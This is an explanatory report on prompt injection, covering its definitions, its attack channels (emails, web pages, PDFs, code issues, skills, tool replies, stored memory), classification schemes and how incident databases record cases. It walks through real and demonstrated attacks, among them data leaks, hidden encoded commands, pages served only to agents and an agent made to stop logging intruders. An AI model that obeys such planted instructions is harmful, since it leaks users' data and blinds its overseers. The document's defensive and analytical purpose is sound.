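# Attack channels of prompt injection and how incident statistics are collected

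## What prompt injection is and what can be counted

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The attacker puts instructions into something the model reads, and the model then does things that the application's developer or user did not intend. The attacker may type the instructions into a chat box or put them in a web page, email or file that the model opens while working for someone else.

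Security practitioners have ranked prompt injection as their top concern for three years running in a list published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. But it would not make the top ten if the ranking used recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, from August 2026. Knowing how the attack works and at which points it can be counted helps explain this gap.

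### One input, several authors

A language model receives a single input, the prompt, which is a string of text split into short units called tokens. The application assembles the prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and, in many products, outside material such as search results or pages of a company manual. The system prompt might tell the model to act as a shop's help desk and never promise a refund. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots in which a search component finds documents that match the question and adds them to the prompt. The model receives the instructions, documents and question as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the running system separates the trusted parts from the rest.

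Simon Willison (2022) named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a blog post of 12 September that year. His example was a translation service that adds the customer's text to the end of a fixed sentence asking OpenAI's model GPT-3 to translate whatever follows. If the customer enters an ordinary sentence, GPT-3 translates it. But Riley Goodside had just shown on Twitter that if the text is an order to drop the translation and print a taunt, GPT-3 prints the taunt, even when the fixed sentence warns that the text might contain trick directions.

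Willison, a software developer, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which a website visitor types a database command into a field such as the username and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the data can't be run as a command. Willison wanted the same separation for language models, but in a note added in April 2023 he called it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way current models work.

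The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned against relying on the analogy with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director David C writes that a database engine handles commands and data differently, while a language model treats all its input the same way, using it to predict the next token. He thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully fix the vulnerability. OpenAI has similarly called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

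Developers use special markers to show which parts of a prompt come from the system, the user or an outside source. They train the model to rank these sources, so that it can use information from a web page without following instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models represent these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages in different markers and trained simple classifiers to identify the marker from the model's internal activity alone. When they then gave the model text whose style and label disagreed, the classifiers' predictions mostly matched the style, so a web page that sounded like a user was classified as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

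Models do not obey every command they read. In one of the same team's experiments, most models followed a plain injected command in 0 to 2% of runs, though gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist largely by recognising familiar attacks, which would explain why human testers with time to experiment still succeed.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

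In direct injection, the attacker is the model's user. An early case occurred in September 2022, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. People soon began adding their own instructions to such tweets. The bot revealed its original instructions to one person and, in reply to another, threatened to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

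In indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in outside content that the model reads while serving someone else, without having to converse with the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea when researchers generally assumed that the attacker was the person typing. One of its targets was the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page a user had open. Instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them. David C. gives a more everyday example, in which a recruiter's system asks a model to score job applications. One candidate, who never touches that system, hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that the attack may also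 work without any direct input from the user.

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its own safety rules, for instance by talking it into explaining how to make a drug. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison (2024) rejects that classification in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He says an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI.

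The number of prompt injections counted depends on the definition. Suppose that somebody argues a bare model, with no application around it, out of its safety rules; a customer hijacks a translation service; and a job applicant uses a hidden line of text to manipulate a recruiter's system. All three are prompt injections under OWASP's definition, two are under Willison's, and one is under OpenAI's. Ahmed and colleagues count only one kind of jailbreak as direct injection, a user's attempt to give the model a new, unrestricted persona. Whether an injection must be intentional is also unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the 2026 OWASP list covers input from legitimate users as well as attackers, so an accident could qualify.

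### Why agents raise the stakes

An agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions, such as browsing, sending mail or running code. A tool is a function that the application lets the model call. The model writes a request, and the application carries it out and adds the result to the model's input as text. A tool can therefore both bring an attacker's instructions into the input and carry them out.

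A model that can only write summaries will, at worst, write a bad summary. David C describes the model in a larger system as an "inherently confusable deputy" because it holds powers that the attacker lacks, and the attacker tries to persuade it to use them. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that an agent is vulnerable to theft of private data if it has access to such data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Willison welcomed a broader rule from Meta that also covers agents able to change things, but he pointed out that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do damage even when no private data is involved.

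### From placed text to recorded incident

Prompt injection can be counted at seven points between an attacker's idea and a database entry. People who can see one of these points often cannot see the next.

| Stage | What one unit of the count is | Who is in a position to count |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | An injected text, or a copy of it, that exists somewhere | Operators of mail filters and web scanners |
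| Read | An occasion on which a model took the text in | The company that runs the assistant |
| Followed | An occasion on which the model did what the text asked | That company, or researchers in a test |
| Harm | A loss, such as a payment or a leaked file | The victim |
| Noticed | A case that someone traced back to injected text | Investigators, security staff |
| Published | A public account of a case | Anyone who looks for it |
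| Recorded | An entry in a database | The database's editors |

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) relays an example from the security company Barracuda, an invoice email with a hidden block. The block contains an instruction for the AI that summarises the recipient's inbox to add a false priority task, changing a supplier's payment details. The email's path from here on is illustrative.

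Once the attacker sends the email, the text is *placed*. If a thousand employees receive it, a mail filter might log one campaign or a thousand messages, and either would be a fair count of attempts. Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign it analysed was. On the web, placed text may not be an attempt at all. When Google looked for typical injection phrases on public pages in 2026, most of the hits from a simple search were harmless, many of them in research papers and articles explaining the attack.

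For a model to read the hidden text in the email, the message has to get past the spam filter and reach someone who uses an AI assistant, and no software along the way can strip that text out. An employee without an assistant sees only an invoice. Without the assistant's logs, an outside observer can't tell whether a model read the hidden text, which is one reason David C advises companies to consider keeping the model's full input and output.

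Whether the model *follows* the text can vary from one run to the next. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a real email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails about a new-employee process. A different request might well have produced a different rate. Anyone measuring success also has to decide what counts as following the text. Ahmed and colleagues use a separate criterion for each goal an attacker might have: a measurable departure from the chatbot's set role, a near-verbatim leak of confidential text, or an output that trips a content filter. For the invoice email, the obvious criterion is whether the false task appears in the summary, but a summary that mentions the task and calls it suspicious would be hard to score.

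*Harm* also requires human error. The employee has to believe the summary and change the bank details, and no colleague may catch the change before the money leaves. Software can also prevent harm at this stage. OpenAI says that most of the attacks on ChatGPT it knows of fail because the model refuses. In the rare cases where the model follows the injected instructions, a separate check looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to a third party, then either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. Those cases would be counted as followed instructions but not as losses.

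If the money is sent, the company will probably find out when the real supplier asks for payment, and will naturally assume it was ordinary invoice fraud. To notice the prompt injection, somebody has to open the raw email, find the hidden block and connect it with a summary that may no longer exist. Some attackers remove the evidence themselves. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, from October 2026, Adrien Merveille of the security firm Check Point describes a company that used AI agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. Intruders wrote an instruction into a free-text field of their web requests, and the agent stopped recording their activity until a later hidden message told it to resume. Companies can also notice an attack early. A mail filter may catch the invoice email before any model reads it, and David C points out that failed tool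 calls can expose an attacker who is still refining an attack.

Next, someone has to *publish* the case. The defrauded company may tell only its bank and insurer, whereas a firm that sells email security has good reason to write up even a message that harmed nobody. Published cases therefore lean towards what researchers and vendors find, and they don't show how many victims stayed silent.

Last, an editor or a program has to find the account and *record* it, under rules that differ between databases. The Twitter bot of 2022 is Incident 352 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Four reports are attached to the entry. One of them, *Report 2093*, is Willison's own blog post, which is mostly about the translation trick and other demonstrations. A single entry can also cover many emails. *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting*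 (2026) is one entry in the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Those emails hid harmless filler to confuse spam filters, so they were not prompt injection, but a million invoice emails containing prompt injections could also be recorded as one entry.

### Attempts, flaws, demonstrations and harm

The invoice email is an attempt from the moment the attacker sends it, whether or not it leads to a payment, which is the harmful event. The flaw is the weakness in the assistant that lets hidden text in an email steer its summaries. It exists even if no one ever uses it, and attackers can use one flaw in any number of attempts. A vulnerability record, such as a software maker's advisory, describes the flaw and doesn't have to involve a victim. EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became public in 2025, is an example of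 a flaw. A researcher who sends such an email to a test account and films the result has produced a proof of concept.

Published accounts often mix demonstrations with real attacks, so their examples can't all be counted as incidents. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, an April 2026 article on a Center for Internet Security report, presents its examples as proof-of-concept scenarios. One is a demonstration in which a coding assistant sent a cloud access key to an outside address. Another is Morris II, an email worm that shows how an injected prompt could copy itself from one message to the next. But the examples also include a real attack, a July 2025 update to Amazon's Q coding extension that contained a prompt telling the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon's cloud division issued a patch two days later. The article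 mentions no deleted files, so by its account the attack was an attempt with no known loss.

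## The channels through which injected instructions reach a model

Attackers can get instructions into a model's input through an invoice email, among other channels. The channel determines who can attempt an attack and who might notice it. Anyone with an email account can email a stranger, but an attacker needs access to a software company's code to change its official update.

AI companies intend some parts of a model's input to carry more authority than others. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises several vendors' documents as a ranking. The platform's system prompt has full authority, the application developer's prompt has high authority and the user's message has medium authority. Web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files, tool replies, messages from other agents, automatically saved memories and text that a user quotes inside a message should have none. In a prompt injection,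 text with little or no authority overrides instructions that outrank it.

### The chat box

Anyone who can use the product can type in its chat box, and the model reads the text as the user's message. For a public bot, the possible attackers may include anyone on the internet. The 2022 recruitment bot, for example, followed instructions from anyone who tweeted about remote work. A chatbot on a company's internal network has far fewer possible attackers, and its operator can look up which account typed what.

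### Pasted text, uploads and pre-filled links

Users also give the model text that a stranger may have written. They paste an email into the chat box and ask for a reply, or upload a PDF and ask for a summary. They may also click a link whose address contains a prompt, which opens the assistant with that prompt already filled in.

Users could read what they paste or upload, but few people check every page of a long PDF. If an assistant immediately submits the prompt from a pre-filled link, the user has no chance to read it first.

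*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user asked Claude, which was operating a computer, to follow setup instructions in a PDF. Claude rejected a destructive command when the PDF stated it openly. The attack succeeded when the PDF contained an encoded version of the command, with instructions to decode and run it. A person reading the PDF would have seen the encoded command but not understood it.

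In another case, the instruction was in a spreadsheet cell. When a user asked a command-line program with a built-in language model about one customer, the instruction made the model collect information from other rows and write it as control characters, codes that tell a terminal window how to behave. The Mac's Terminal program interpreted the codes and sent a network request containing the data, although the model had only produced text and had not called a tool.

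### Web pages

Anyone who runs a website can put instructions on its pages, and people who post comments or reviews can put them on other people's sites. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the language models that read these pages include those built into browsers, search engines, customer-support bots and security scanners. The user may never open the page, and even a user who does can miss instructions in invisible type or in a comment in the page's code.

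A website can also show agents a different page from the one people see. Help Net Security's *Stealthy attack serves poisoned web pages only to AI agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by Shaked Zychlinski of the software company JFrog. Web-browsing agents are easy to recognise from their automation software, behaviour and network connections. Zychlinski built an internal website that served a harmless page to people and a malicious one to agents, and the attack worked on agents running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone investigating the address would see the harmless page, as would a standard security crawler, so a scan of the web can miss such a site.

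An attacker can also split the instructions across pages. In a demonstration against Devin, a coding agent, one page made Devin start a web server that exposed its files and then visit a second page. The second page made Devin open the server to the public internet and leak the address. Chang and colleagues point out that a filter that checks each input separately may miss such an attack.

Researchers, as well as criminals, hide instructions on web pages. In October 2026, a group of researchers calling themselves the "swarmchasers" was tracking AI agents on Tencent's cloud that had tried more than 2,600 times to get data from Amap, Alibaba's map service. The agents seemed to be reading the group's report. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* recounts that the researchers therefore added invisible text to the page, inviting bots to write to an inbox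 for help and asking which model they were, what their task was and who operated them. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that the invitation contained false claims about what the help service had already done for other agents. Agents wrote back, including one that said it was checking map information but declined to give details of its system, citing security.

### Email, calendars and shared documents

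Anyone who knows an email address can send text to its inbox, and a meeting invitation can add text to a calendar. Anyone with edit permission can add text to a shared document. Office assistants search all of these to answer questions, so they may read a message the recipient has never opened.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-known email case. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot leak data the recipient had access to. The attack was zero-click, meaning the victim did not have to open a link or approve anything. Damianakis and Psounis include it among the working exploits that vendors have confirmed.

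Some applications trust internal email more than external email. Chang and colleagues note that the same instruction can then be treated as trusted or untrusted depending on whether an employee or a stranger sent it. A dishonest employee could exploit this.

The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, groups email, shared drives and help-desk ticket systems under one technique in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* warns that planted text may stay in these systems for a long time and affect several users and AI tools. AI tools could therefore read one planted document dozens of times, months apart.

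### Code repositories, issue reports and software packages

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. On a public project, outsiders can usually file an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. A developer may then ask a coding agent to read the issue and fix the problem.

In the GitHub issue case, an attacker posted a public issue that looked like an ordinary bug report. The user asked an agent to deal with it, and the agent could access the user's private repositories as well as the public one. The injected instruction made the agent publish information from the private repositories in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone visiting the public project could read. The user could have read the malicious text, but it was written to look like part of the job. Chang and colleagues note that the attack was designed to leave the requested work intact,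 so a user who checked only whether the agent had dealt with the issue might see nothing wrong.

Packages reach the model when people install software from a developer or company because they trust the publisher. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* lists code-sharing sites, package registries and dedicated tool-sharing sites as places where attackers can publish such software, and warns that the registries may be largely unregulated.

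One demonstration used a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The attacker took a legitimate skill on security practices from a collection that OpenAI curates and added instructions in invisible characters. When the user called up the skill in Claude, the model received hidden instructions to run a command the attacker chose. A person reading the file normally would have seen only the original advice.

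In a July 2025 attack, an outsider got a destructive prompt into the code of Amazon's Q coding extension, and Amazon shipped it to users in an official update. Users had no obvious reason to suspect the update, since it came through the usual channel.

### Tool descriptions and tool replies

When a model uses a tool, it reads a description of what the tool does and what information it needs, as well as the reply to each call. Users often see neither the description nor the replies. The tool's maker writes the description, but a reply may contain text from the maker, the company running the service, or any stranger whose content the service stores.

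Many agents, including the one in the GitHub case, connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications use tools and data from other providers. Damianakis and Psounis rank tool descriptions from the application's own developer high in authority, but place those that arrive through MCP at the bottom because the protocol treats them as untrusted by default.

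A recent case of injection through a tool's replies involves Alibaba Cloud's official command-line program, which customers use to query their servers and bills. On 1 December 2026 a developer posting as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX reported that it had returned instructions meant for his AI agent. His queries had worked normally for about an hour before they began to fail, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Some of them returned a 7,153-byte block of text that asked the agent for:

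- the computer's login name, public IP address and the email address in its Git settings;
- the location of the project's code repository;
- the agent's name and model;
- its task, operating instructions, limits and tools.

ZengLeiPro's queries needed none of this. He sent nothing back, and no evidence has emerged that any agent did.

He then checked whether somebody had tampered with his connection. According to *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he sent requests with other programs and got the same text if they identified themselves exactly as Alibaba's tool did. The text disappeared when he changed the version number in that identification. The connection also had a valid Alibaba certificate. He ran all these checks on his own machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

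But Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the prompt. It said that frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse system, which blocked the requests and asked for details to help separate suspicious automation from ordinary use. It promised to stop using prompts as countermeasures. The company's explanation doesn't account for why ZengLeiPro could also get the text with a single request. The Hacker News suggests that his earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace, but nobody has established this.

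### Stored memory and retrieval databases

Some assistants save notes about a user and read them again in later conversations. An attacker usually has no direct access to these notes and has to make the assistant write them.

In one demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, a user asked for a summary of an apparently ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Copilot wrote the summary and then, because of the injected text, asked whether it had been helpful. Any reply made Copilot save a malicious instruction to its memory, where it persisted across conversations and affected later answers containing the user's secrets. The user had no reason to connect the question with the later behaviour.

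Deleting the Einstein document would not have removed the saved instruction. Chang and colleagues add that an application may treat a stored rule as trusted guidance even if the rule came from an untrusted file. Such an attack is also hard to trace, because the text that affects today's answer may have arrived through another channel weeks ago.

Anyone who can add a document to a retrieval database, the collection that a chatbot searches, can use it to inject instructions. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* notes that an attacker can tailor a document to come up whenever somebody asks a particular question. The user sees the answer and perhaps a list of sources. As an example, PromptRiskDB, a third-party website that republishes ATLAS data, cites an August 2024 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor that attackers could use indirect injection to extract private data from Slack AI, the assistant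 in the workplace chat service Slack.

### Messages from other agents

When one agent gives part of a task to another, its message becomes part of the other agent's input. The user often sees only the final result. An outsider would normally reach this channel by injecting instructions into an agent that reads email or web pages and having it pass them on.

Morris II, a self-copying email worm, comes close to this because one person's assistant passes the malicious text to another's. Each copy travels by email, so a database could reasonably file the case under either channel.

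### Images and audio

Injected instructions can also reach a model through pictures and sound, if it accepts them. MITRE gives the examples of screenshots and invoices whose text a program extracts and passes to the model. Anyone who can send a picture can try this, and the recipient may not notice small or faint writing in it. A filter that checks only the text of an email won't find words in an attached image.

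Researchers can also alter the pixels of an image or the sound in a recording so that a model reacts to the file even though it contains no readable instruction. Damianakis and Psounis exclude these alterations from their scheme but include written or spoken instructions, which they classify by the words used.

### How four schemes classify the attacks

OWASP's list, MITRE's ATLAS, Damianakis and Psounis's PIAtlas, and Chang and colleagues' nine-dimension taxonomy each classify prompt injection for a different purpose, and only some of them include the channel in the classification.

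OWASP's 2026 list of risks for people who build applications has one entry for prompt injection, which gives channels as examples. According to a detailed paraphrase by Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, the channels include user text, retrieved content, tool output, images, audio, video, stored memory and the model's own intermediate reasoning. An injection is direct if the input comes from the user or somebody with the user's access path, and indirect if the model takes in outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw.

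Some related attacks fall under other entries. Supply Chain covers where a tool came from. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers flaws in the search that selects documents for a model, which attackers can exploit without writing any instructions. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), Improper Output Handling now includes terminal windows that act on control characters. The spreadsheet attack could therefore belong there as well as under Prompt Injection.

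The project's leaders also distinguish this list from OWASP's Top 10 for agents. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes them as saying that the risk moves to the agent list "the moment that model becomes an actor". Applied strictly, this rule would remove the GitHub and Alibaba cases from the LLM list. But the LLM list's prompt injection entry includes tool output and stored memory as routes, so the two lists overlap. OWASP advises people to read both.

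**MITRE ATLAS** describes an attack as a series of steps. Writing input that makes a model act in unintended ways is technique AML.T0051, which MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* divides into three sub-types:

- MITRE's *Direct* is for an adversary who is a user of the model.
- MITRE's *Indirect* is for text or other media that the model takes in through a separate data channel, such as a database or website.
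- MITRE's *Triggered* is for an injection that a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off.

These sub-types can overlap because Direct and Indirect describe how the text arrives, while Triggered describes what makes it take effect. For example, a malicious email could be both Indirect and Triggered if an agent automatically reads each new message.

ATLAS also has separate techniques for several of the channels. Besides those for public-facing applications and retrieval databases, it has *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers documents planted where an agent's tool will fetch them, and *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, which covers a malicious tool that the victim uses. A complete ATLAS description of one attack may therefore list the planting of the text, its retrieval and the injection.

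In **PIAtlas**, from October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis classify injected instructions by how the attacker constructs the text, and record the channel separately as metadata. Each of their six classes corresponds to something an attacker can manipulate: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily someone inspecting it could read it, the reason given for complying, the situation or role it describes, and the form of the response it asks for. Text that imitates a system prompt therefore belongs to the same class whether it arrives in a chat message or on a web page.

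PIAtlas defines the model's input as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user's message and $d$ is a set of outside data, such as web pages and tool replies. Attacker-written text is a direct injection if it appears in $u$ and an indirect one if it appears in $d$. An injection also requires an instruction from the application or user for the attack to override, so PIAtlas, like Willison, does not count the jailbreak of a bare model as an injection.

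**The nine-dimension taxonomy**, from November 2026, covers only indirect injection. Chang and colleagues answer nine two-way questions about each attack, which gives 512 possible combinations:

1. Does the application trust the source of the text?
2. Is the attack in one piece or several?
3. Can the user see the text?
4. Can a reader understand it without decoding it?
5. Does it wait for a particular condition?
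6. Does it aim to change the agent's memory or settings?
7. Is it about the same subject as the user's task?
8. Does it aim to change the agent's actions, or only the content of its calls and answers?
9. Does it aim to let the user's task finish correctly?

The channel alone doesn't determine whether an instruction is an attack, because an email, a skill or another agent's message can each be trusted or untrusted, depending on the application's rules. The user's request can also matter. The same sentence in a document may be an attack when the user wants a summary and a legitimate instruction when the user asks the agent to do what the document says.

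The paper's six public cases, chosen to differ from each other, are the GitHub issue, the invisible skill text, the spreadsheet, the PDF, Copilot's memory and Devin's two web pages. For each of the nine questions, both possible answers appear at least once among the cases. Only the skill came from a trusted source, and only the Copilot attack was meant to change the agent's memory. The answers about the agent's memory, its actions and the user's task record what the attacker intended, so a failed attack gets the same labels on those points as a successful one. Someone counting harm would have to record the outcome separately.

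PIAtlas and the nine-dimension taxonomy also treat concealment differently. Damianakis and Psounis count white text on a white page as delivery, because the model still receives the same words. They count encoding as construction, because it changes what the model receives. Chang and colleagues classify both, under their questions about seeing the text and understanding it.

### Hard cases for direct and indirect injection

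Direct and indirect injection are easy to tell apart when it is clear who wrote the instructions, who delivered them and who would be harmed, but some cases mix these roles. In a direct injection, a user might write an attack and type it into a shop's chatbot, with the shop as the likely victim. In EchoLeak, an indirect injection, an outsider wrote the email, Copilot retrieved it and the recipient's organisation stood to lose data.

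Suppose a user pastes poisoned text from a web page into a chat. A stranger wrote the instruction, but the user sent it and is the likely victim. By OWASP's definition this looks direct, because the user supplied the input, and OWASP wrote in 2025 that a direct injection can be unintentional. PIAtlas gives conflicting answers. Its formula makes the case direct because the text is in the user's message. But its attacker description requires acting as the user, and its ranking gives quoted text no more authority than a web page.

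**A pre-filled link** hides the prompt's author even better, because the model receives what appears to be an ordinary message from the user. The attacker writes the prompt and the user delivers it by clicking the link, which may put the user's data at risk. The attack fits OWASP's idea of direct injection because the prompt arrives through the user's access path. It also fits OWASP's description of indirect injection, because the user may neither have written nor seen the prompt. In ATLAS, the click makes it a good match for the Triggered category.

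A job applicant can hide instructions in an uploaded CV, which the recruiter's software then passes to a model. This injection is indirect because the recruiter is the model's user. The employer and the other applicants bear the harm. If the employer replaced the upload form with a chatbot that interviewed candidates, the applicant would become the user, and typing the same instructions into the chat would be direct injection.

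With **a poisoned package**, the attacker writes the instruction, a publisher may distribute it, and the victim installs it. The Amazon Q prompt followed this path and put the extension's users at risk of losing their files. PIAtlas's definition covers attacker text in the user's message or in outside data, so it would not cover a package that adds text to the application's own standing instructions. OWASP could also classify the Amazon Q case under Supply Chain, since the attacker got in through the software's distribution.

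Alibaba Cloud, which ran the service, wrote the prompts, and its servers sent them as tool replies, so the route was indirect. The customer would have lost private information if his agent had complied. Whether there was an attacker is doubtful, because Alibaba says that it was defending itself. MITRE's definitions all require an adversary. If prompt injection means making a model follow instructions that its user and developer did not intend, Alibaba's motive is irrelevant and the prompts were an attempt at it. The same reasoning applies to the swarmchasers, who asked agents similar questions without their operator's consent, so an editor who recorded Alibaba's text but not theirs would be judging motives.

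The table applies the published definitions of OWASP and ATLAS to six cases. Other readings are possible, especially for the pasted text.

| Case | OWASP's 2026 list | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a stranger's poisoned text | Direct injection, because the user supplies it | No exact fit: the adversary is not the user, and the text does not come through a separate data channel |
| User clicks a pre-filled link | Direct injection, through the user's access path | Triggered injection |
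| Applicant hides text in a CV | Indirect injection | Indirect injection, after Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| User installs a poisoned agent tool | Supply Chain, Prompt Injection or both | Poisoned AI Agent Tool, followed by LLM Prompt Injection |
| Spreadsheet cell leaks data through Terminal | Prompt Injection and Improper Output Handling | Indirect injection |
| Alibaba Cloud's tool sends prompts to an agent | Indirect injection, through tool output | Indirect injection, but only if Alibaba counts as an adversary |

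Even a single classification scheme can put one case in two categories. In February 2026 the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated a web page that made the agent OpenClaw run a malicious script without alerting the user. PromptRiskDB describes the case as an indirect prompt injection but lists it on both its Direct and Indirect pages, so adding up the cases on the two pages would count it twice.

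## Public incident databases

Whether a prompt injection appears in incident statistics depends partly on who adds entries to the database and what rules they follow. Some databases include only incidents with a victim, while others also include demonstrations or warnings about future risks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, and that AI developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find in their own systems.

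### The AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which relies on the public and on specialists to send in material. A news article, court filing or other document about an event is a *report*, and the event itself is an *incident*. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, describe how one leads to the other:

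1. A contributor submits a report through a web form, with the document's title, author, dates, address and full text.
2. An editor searches the database for the same event. If it is already there, the editor attaches the report to the existing incident.
3. If the event is new, the editor checks that it is a specific event, that an AI system was involved and helped to cause it, that it did harm or nearly did, and that at least one source supports the account.
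4. If the event passes, the editor writes a title and a short description, chooses a date, and names the system, its developer, whoever used it and whoever suffered.

Editors normally treat a later lawsuit or official investigation as another report on the same incident. They can also treat a coordinated campaign as a single incident, although they may add a separate entry for a victim whose case is well documented.

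*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that the database held more than 750 incidents in September 2024. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, or about four reports per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

For prompt injection, the requirement of harm is the hardest to meet. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude proof-of-concept attacks. A vulnerability that nobody has exploited is generally an *issue*, a category for dangers that have not yet led to a harmful event. The category goes back to 2022, when *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of such reports in the review queue. Before then, the people who gathered early entries for the database searched Google and left out results that were hypothetical,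 academic or harmless.

An attack that causes no loss can still qualify as a near harm if a real target was in danger and something outside the AI system prevented the damage. For example, it would be a near harm if the hidden text in the invoice email changed the assistant's summary and a colleague stopped an employee who was about to pay the wrong account. If the assistant had recognised and ignored the hidden text, the case would usually not qualify, because editors don't count attacks stopped by a built-in safeguard that works as designed. An assistant with better defences will therefore produce fewer entries, even if attackers send it just as many emails.

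The AI Incident Database recorded the 2022 hijacking of a Twitter bot through users' public posts as *Incident 352*, which lists Stephan de Vries as the harmed party. Under the October 2026 guide, editors might have classified the case as an issue instead, because they now look for consequences beyond a false or offensive reply, such as a disclosure of private information or an unauthorised action.

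The database has no field for the attack channel. Some entries include optional classifications that cover causes of failure. Anyone who wants to know how many entries concern prompt injection, and how many of those attacks came by email or web page, has to read the entries. A keyword search is not enough, because the database also includes a news report on research demonstrations, one of which used a poisoned calendar invitation to activate a boiler.

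Atherton and McGregor warn that the collection probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. It probably under-represents harm inside private organisations. A changed bank account number in an email summary, for example, would probably be missed because it is neither spectacular nor public.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD fills its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the groups each day have tags related to AI. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, removes the groups that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An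 incident has led to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of legal rights, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm.

The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label. If GPT-4o first labelled an event an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, the event is relabelled a hazard. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, summary and other details from three articles by different outlets. It also compares the event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to group it with any of them.

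The monitor collects articles for four days after an event. Later articles are likely to become a separate entry, so a story that returns to the news can be counted twice. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) encountered this double counting when they searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the issue in general.

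In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The newest entries included Elon Musk's warnings that AI could cause human extinction and a warning from Denmark's central bank about cyber risks. Both were listed as hazards, so the total is not a count of harmful events.

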